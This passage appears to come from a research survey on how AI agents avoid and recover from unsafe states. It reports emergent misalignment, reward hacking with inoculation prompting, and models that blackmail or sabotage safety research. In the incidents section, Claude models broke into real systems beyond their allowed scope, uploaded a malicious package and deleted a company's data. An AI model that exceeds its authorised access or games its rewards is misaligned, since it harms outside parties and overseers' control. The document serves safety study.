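In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem more to how training works. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many positions in the reply. Late tokens affect few other predictions, so the training signal weakens toward the end of the reply and leaves some of the original model's tendencies in place.

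An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), describes a test of whether those preferences matter. At each step, the researchers reduced the probability of tokens that the original model favoured more than the safety-trained one did. For replies given a bad start of four tokens, this cut the rate of harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%. The old preferences therefore seem to keep a harmful answer going, but the test does not show why training left them in place. Qi and colleagues fixed most of the problem with a few hundred examples and an ordinary training method, which suggests that missing examples matter more than a weak training signal.

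### Does a model infer its character from its own actions?

A model trained to predict text can wrongly treat its own choices as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

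If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because that was true in every recording, and it is wrong half the time. To avoid this mistake, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention, which provides no evidence about where the prize is. The probability that the prize is in the chosen box then stays at one half until the box is open.

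The same reasoning may apply when the hidden fact is an author's character rather than the location of the prize. Suppose a model is writing an assistant's replies and gives a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant misbehaves at 50% of steps, and a decent one at 0.1%. The chance of misconduct at the first step is then about 0.6%. If misconduct occurs, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the assistant is malicious to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%, and the chance of misconduct at the next step rises to 42%. That chance would have stayed at 0.6% if the model had attributed the first act to its own random sampling.

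In this example, good behaviour can make recovery less likely. If decent assistants misbehaved at 1% of steps instead of 0.1%, a single lapse would be weaker evidence of malice, and the chance of misconduct at the next step would be 17% instead of 42%. But safety training may also make the malicious character less likely initially, which would make recovery more likely. The calculation shows how avoidance training could lower r, but not that it does.

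This mechanism resembles self-conditioning, in which errors in the context lead to more errors, but misconduct can also spread to unrelated subjects. The best-known evidence for such spread comes from training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o was trained to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

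In a second version of the training data, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not show broad misconduct in the original tests. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from the request, which gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing it. This fits the idea that models learn something about the character behind an action as well as the action itself.

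### Telling the model that the misconduct is allowed

Developers can use this finding to limit the damage from reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any tests can run. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to do this in reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research. They then told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still hacked, but Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%.

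In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague, while models that had permission to cheat behaved about as well as those that never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so the effect may depend on the model or the details of training.

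Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. A model's stated opinion of an act is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave after committing it.

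A fix that works in ordinary tests may still fail when something in the context resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on mixtures of flawed code and ordinary conversations, with up to 90% code. The models gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When an instruction asked for answers in the form of Python code, models trained on 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

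Training the model on 10,000 ordinary conversations after training it on the flawed code worked better. The rate was near zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction.

Inoculation can turn the instruction that permits a behavior into a trigger for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched details of Hitler's life, along with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the prompt left out that instruction, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without it. When the prompt included it, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

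These experiments trained models to copy prepared answers, which may exaggerate the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and both features seem to help. After training on its own false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the inoculation instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

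A model's earlier misconduct could also act as a trigger, since it too resembles the training data. However, these experiments do not test this directly, because their triggers were in the instructions and questions.

### What Claude models did after reaching real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

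Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security firm's database. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. It continued until the company's server stopped responding.

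Two other models stopped or tried to stop. An internal research model broke into an outside system, then recognised a real company's name and ended its attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making the target unreachable. The command to abandon the task did not work, and the model tried seven more times during a session in which it also broke into an outside system.

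Anthropic replayed the records from selected points to find out what would have made the models stop. In one test, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and 40% when three did. The reminder was still in the context after those turns, but it had less effect. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

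The internal model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the record from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. In another test, Anthropic told the model it could quit without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It quit in every replay that began when it found its target missing, but in only 40% of those that began later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

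Neither shallow alignment nor a malicious character fully explains these records. The models did not write as a malicious character would. During the incident, Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, and it clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. Separate copies of it, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

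This may be a version of the mistake with the boxes. If an assistant that would never attack a real company has just attacked a company, a model can explain the record by concluding that the company is not real. The evidence for this is weak, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm only slightly less often right after a dangerous action (13% of the time) than after other actions (17%). Its reasoning could also be explained by a strong drive to finish the task, or by training in simulated environments, where it was usually correct to conclude that a company was not real.

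Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models, had described milder cases. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to take part in it. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that newer models still sometimes reason in this biased way, but much less often than older ones.

Anthropic also replayed the incidents with nine different models. Every model starts from the same hazardous states, so the replays compare recovery directly. The table shows approximate results for three of the models.

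| Point where the replay began | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to uploading the package | 23% held back | 100% held back | 85% held back |
| Internal model starts to attack outside systems | 38% held back | Near 0% held back | 75% held back |
| Internal model recognises a real company | Under 1% backed off | 0% backed off | 14% backed off |

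The first two rows cover only the model's next turn, while the last allows up to ten actions. Even with more opportunities to stop, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much worse in the last row, where the record already contained a long attack, than in the first two. The measures differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Opus 5 was already near zero in the second row, so it had almost no room to do worse. Its results also show that a model can recover reliably from one bad start and almost never from another. In all but one of these cases, the model was continuing another model's record, and it might respond differently to its own.

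Practice at accepting failure may help. Mythos 5's final training omitted some exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. Biased reasoning averaged about 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in a version trained with a wider range of alignment exercises, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

### Does it help to remove bad examples from training data?

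If models learn bad characters from text, developers could try removing that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training data. For two others, they added artificial documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between a good and a bad action.

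| Training data | Bad choices in scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The added documents showed an AI facing a temptation and explained why it rejected the bad option. Filtering cannot supply such examples. The advantage remained after later safety training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

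OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives reason for caution. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on some of the same documents, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. The documents still affected its answers to Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less. In more realistic conversations and tasks, a model trained on documents about good AI and one trained on documents about bad AI behaved similarly on most tests. The model trained on bad examples did better on one test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that reading about failures may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later. But OpenAI used only one type of document and added it late in training, so earlier or more varied examples might have had more effect.

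Removing all bad examples from the training data may even make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic language by default, but were also better at recognising it.

The researchers then looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to toxicity, and shifted the activity away from it as the model wrote. After this correction, models trained on some toxic text were less toxic than those trained only on clean text, although too much toxic text made the results worse again. One explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so toxicity is hard to suppress without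 disturbing them. However, toxic language is much simpler than a long attack on a company, and the benefit depended on correcting the model while it was in use.

All three studies mainly test whether a model starts to misbehave, so they provide more evidence about p than about r.

### Rehearsed cases or reasons?

Developers who include examples of good conduct must decide what the examples should teach. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of examples on Claude Sonnet 4. It tested whether the model would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when this would help it reach a goal. These tests also begin before the model has done anything wrong.

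The first attempt, training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed the right action, so the difference came from the quality of the responses, including the reasons they gave.

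Another drawback of training on cases like those in the test is that it can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on them reduced misconduct about as much as the best set of rehearsed cases, with about 1/28 of the text, and the model also did better on a broader set of tests. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As a last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants the model to have. Without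 that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

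## How can an agent be trained and tested for both avoidance and recovery?

Avoidance and recovery need different tests. A tester can measure the entry rate, p, in ordinary episodes, but will learn little about the recovery rate, r, if the agent seldom gets into danger. When p is 0.1%, the tester has to run about 200,000 episodes to see 200 entries.

### Starting the test in danger

A seeded start is a run that begins in a hazardous state prepared in advance, so 200 runs give 200 attempts at recovery. If the agent recovers in about half of them, the margin of error for the recovery rate r is about 7 percentage points (95% confidence). The tester can also start two agents from the same states, so neither looks better just because it tends to enter milder danger.

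Seeded starts provide no evidence about p, so the tester still needs to run ordinary episodes. If the agent completes 3,000 of those without entering danger, p is probably below 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

The prepared states may also differ from those the agent would reach by itself. Suppose half of the prepared states are mild, with a 90% chance of recovery, and half are severe, with a 10% chance. The agent will score 50% on the test. But if 90% of the states it reaches by itself are severe, its real recovery rate is 18%. A tester who reports the results for each kind of state separately can recalculate r for any mix.

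An agent that can correct another agent's mistakes may also be unable to correct its own. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of teaching a model to correct computer programs. When the model repaired faulty programs written by another model, the two methods had similar success rates, 59.8% and 60.6%. When it tried to improve its own first attempts, its accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points with the first method and rose by 12.2 with the second. A test that used only the other model's mistakes would have missed this difference.

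One solution is to collect seeded starts from the agent's own failures. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same check five times in a row, and made two copies of each final state, including the agent's context and files. Agents that carried on from there completed 8% of the tasks, while agents that could return to an earlier point completed 30%. Both figures cover only runs in which the agent was already stuck, so neither is a general recovery rate. Testers also have to collect new failures whenever training changes the agent, because its typical mistakes may change too.

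An agent may also recognise a prepared state as artificial, for example because its records describe actions it would never have taken. It might then behave more carefully than usual, or less carefully if it believes nothing real is at stake. Testing the agent in a few dangerous states it reached on its own can reveal a large difference in recovery rates. Suppose it recovers from 80% of prepared states but only two of the first ten it reached itself. If its true recovery rate were 80% in both cases, the chance of a result that bad would be less than one in 10,000.

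### What the training methods need

Training can also use seeded starts, but the agent needs some way to learn what to do in them. The main methods differ in where they get this information.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model shares control with the learner | A model that can recover from the learner's mistakes | An answer from the stronger model at every turn |
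| The learner earns rewards for improving its own answers | An automatic check of whether an answer is right | Many attempts, and a reward that may have side effects |
| People take over from a robot and show it how to recover | Skilled operators who watch the robot | Human time and longer runs |
| A program restores an earlier state | An environment that it can save and restore | Storage, and no protection against effects elsewhere |

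### Sharing control with a stronger model

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to agents that repair software. In DAgger, an expert shows what to do in the states a learner reaches. The learners were two small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in programming. In each turn, an agent takes one action, such as editing a file or running a test, and sees the result.

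1. At the start of each turn, choose the teacher with probability β and the learner otherwise.
2. Ask the teacher what it would do, and record its answer even if the learner has control.
3. Carry out the chosen model's action, and continue until the run ends.
4. Discard runs that do not end with a valid submission. Train the learner to predict the teacher's recorded answers in the rest.
5. Repeat for five rounds of 512 tasks. Set β to 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 after that.

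Sharing control with the teacher keeps the learner from spending its early runs completely lost. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real problems in public software projects.

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter learner | 8-billion-parameter learner |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
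| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Distillation: the learner acts alone and the teacher scores its words | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| The learner starts and the teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| The learner and teacher share turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Sharing turns gave the best result for both learners, but for the smaller one its lead over distillation was only about 18 of 466 tasks, which could be due to chance. (The full test has 500 tasks, but 34 would not run on the researchers' system.) Sharing turns also requires only the teacher's answers, while distillation requires the probabilities the teacher gives to each word, which companies often keep private.

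The comparison is less fair to reinforcement learning because it used 293 training tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338. It also learned by comparing eight attempts at the same task, so it learned nothing from tasks where all eight failed.

Even in the last rounds, the teacher took 60% of the turns. The learner had a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of controlling any given three turns in a row, so the training data contained few long chains of its own mistakes. When the learner controlled up to the first 40 turns and the teacher finished, the data contained more of these chains, but the results were slightly worse.

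The scores combine avoidance and recovery. Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the smaller learner's predictions differed from the teacher's in states the learner reached alone. With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 but later rose to 0.126, while with shared turns it stayed near 0.10. This suggests that the learner trained with shared turns behaved more like the teacher after its own mistakes, but running both learners from the same seeded starts would test recovery better.

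### Rewarding a better second answer

A model can also practise on its own mistakes without a teacher. Kumar and colleagues gave a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, two attempts at each mathematics problem. Before the second attempt, they told it that its first answer might be wrong, whether or not it was. The model got 52.6% of the problems right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

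Training the model to copy written corrections helped very little. When Kumar and colleagues trained it on wrong answers paired with right ones, its second attempt was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first. The model got better at correcting the recorded mistakes but worse at correcting those it was now making. This is covariate shift again, because training changes the mistakes the model has to correct.

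The model could also learn to leave every answer unchanged. After training that included examples in which both the first and second answers were right, it neither corrected any wrong answers nor spoiled any right ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar effect, because a model can get as much reward on the training problems by giving its best answer first and repeating it as by learning to correct itself.

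Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for a correct second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore keeps making mistakes that it can practise correcting. In the second stage, it earns a reward for both answers and a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

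r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The table gives the total for two values of α, leaving out a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

| First answer | Second answer | Total with α = 2 | Total with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 1.5 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With α = 2, a model that knows the right answer would earn more by getting it wrong first and then correcting it. With α below 1, two right answers earn the most, which removes this incentive. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1, so their bonus does not rule out deliberate mistakes, but there is little sign that the model made them. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics and fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, or by about two problems, in a programming test.

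After SCoRe training, 64.4% of the model's second answers in mathematics were right, 23 points more than before training. Better first answers account for 7.4 of those points and extra corrections for only 1.2. The model gained the other 14.4 by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so most of the benefit came from learning when not to attempt a recovery. It still fixed only 14.5% of its wrong first answers.

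Another version of the model, trained only to get its first answer right, did slightly better on the first attempt (61.8%) but fell to 59.4% on the second. This supports the view that training a model to avoid mistakes does little to teach it to correct them. But the original model had lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, so the training did not make this problem worse.

### Teaching robots to back up and try again

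People can show a robot how to recover from its own mistakes, but they may not do so unless asked. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found recovery in only 3.7% of the episodes they sampled from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. They decided against asking people to stage failures, because these may not resemble a robot's real failures. Instead, they trained a two-armed robot on ordinary demonstrations, then improved it as follows.

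1. Let the robot attempt the task while a person watches.
2. When failure seems close, the person takes over and moves the robot back to a familiar position.
3. The person then completes the current part of the task.
4. End the attempt there, even if other parts of the task remain.
5. Add the person's actions to the training data, retrain the robot and repeat.

Step 2 often undoes progress, but returning to a familiar position can be much easier to learn than putting a hanger into a shirt collar, because the robot can try again from many positions, while the hanger has to go in one particular place. If a robot succeeds in half its attempts and can always get back to try again, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

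The robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system achieved 75% with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations, though the comparison is rough because the robots and test conditions differed. The method also did better than one that let people take over without first returning the robot to a familiar position.

Successful runs contained more recoveries as training continued and the success rate rose. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that retrying improves performance, although more training could have increased both. Retrying also takes time. In a simulated assembly task, the robot's successful runs were longer than those of robots trained in other ways. That could be a serious drawback when a hazard leaves only a few seconds to act.

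### Restoring an earlier state

Sometimes another program can undo an agent's mistake, so the agent does not need to repair it. AgentRewind saves the agent's context and working files at each decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can choose one of these checkpoints and write a note about what went wrong. The program then restores the context and files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

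In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its data files, including six that were deliberately faulty. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the faulty files. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before that command, kept its earlier repairs, and chose the right setting. An agent that had to restart after each failure recovered the files but lost its repairs every time, and had not finished after 26 restarts.

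On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without checkpoints, 78.0% when it restarted with notes from earlier attempts, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. When another model instead reviewed every action and blocked any it classified as unsafe, the success rate fell to 34.1%. The test counted only completed tasks, so it is unknown whether the blocked actions would have caused harm.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, probably because the context no longer matched the files. Without the note, success was 51.2%, since the agent could repeat the mistake it had just undone. Whenever these agents submitted their work, the test identified the first unmet requirement, an advantage many real agents lack.

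An agent may need practice to use such a tool well. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rewind option in two puzzle games and two text-based simulated worlds. In all four, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse with the option, while agents trained to rewind did better with it, by 1.3 to 10.9 percentage points. When the option was switched off, the agents trained to rewind did about as well as the best of the other agents, so there is little sign that practising with it had made them careless.

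The largest gain was in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze but cannot pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner is normally stuck, but rewinding can undo the push. Rewinding works only if the program controls everything the mistake affected. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's working folder, but it cannot unsend a message or reverse a payment. If rewinding removes a payment from the agent's context and the note does not mention it, the agent may pay again. A safe system therefore needs a separate record of outside actions that rewinding does not erase, and stricter checks before actions it cannot undo.

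### What counts as a good recovery?

When an agent cannot restore the earlier state, it may have to choose among several imperfect repairs. The study of harm recovery by Li and colleagues includes BackBench, which has 50 tasks on a Linux desktop where an agent has already caused harm. In one task, the agent has posted confidential employee data in a public channel instead of a private one. A good response is to delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right place and explain the mistake. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps.

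Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between written plans to find out what people want from a recovery. Raters scored each plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and chose the one they would prefer if the harm had happened to them. With the other scores held equal, an extra point for speed raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29% and an extra point for focus raised them by 28%, while an extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. Surprisingly, the plan's estimated chance of success had no clear effect, perhaps because raters found it hard to judge from a written description.

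The raters often disagreed. Two people judged each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If raters were equally likely to choose either plan, they would agree about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in what people value, though careless or uncertain ratings could also have contributed. Agents may therefore need to ask the person affected, at least when there is time and the options differ in important ways.

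The average preferences were still useful. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten plans for each task and used a small model trained on the ratings to choose one. They estimated that people would prefer the resulting recovery to the agent's usual one 67% of the time.

BackBench ranks agents against each other, so its scores do not give a value of r. It also tells the agent that harm has occurred. An agent that repairs damage well in this test may still fail in use if it does not notice the damage, so testers should also include runs where the agent has to discover the damage itself.

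### Dividing effort between avoidance and recovery

Suppose an agent enters danger in 2% of episodes (p) and recovers in 20% of those (r). If C is the size of the harm when it fails to recover, its expected loss per episode is p × (1 − r) × C = 0.02 × 0.8 × C, or 1.6% of C. Raising r to 60% halves 1 − r, so it reduces the loss to 0.8% of C, the same as halving p to 1%. Doing both would reduce the loss to 0.4% of C.

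The developer should therefore start with whichever change is easier to make. But the choice also depends on side effects, since recovery practice that doubled p would cancel out its benefit. Improving r by the same amount also gets harder as the agent gets better. Halving the loss three times through recovery alone requires raising r from 20% to 60%, then to 80%, then to 90%.

Dead ends limit the recovery rate, r. If half of the entries are dead ends, r cannot exceed 50%, and the agent's rate of 20% means it escapes in 40% of the cases where escape is possible. The table compares four ways of reducing the agent's loss.

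| Change | Loss per episode, as a share of C |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Recover from every state that is not a dead end | 1.0% |
| Halve entries of both kinds | 0.8% |
| Avoid all dead ends, with no change in other entries | 0.6% |
| Avoid all dead ends, and recover from 80% of other entries | 0.2% |

Perfect recovery now saves less than halving p does. In this example, recovery can match that saving only if dead ends make up at most 40% of entries. Avoidance also helps more when it targets dead ends than when it reduces all entries equally.

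The developer therefore needs to know which states are dead ends before deciding what to train. Starting the agent in a suspected dead end can help, because a single escape proves that the state is not one, although repeated failure does not prove that escape is impossible.
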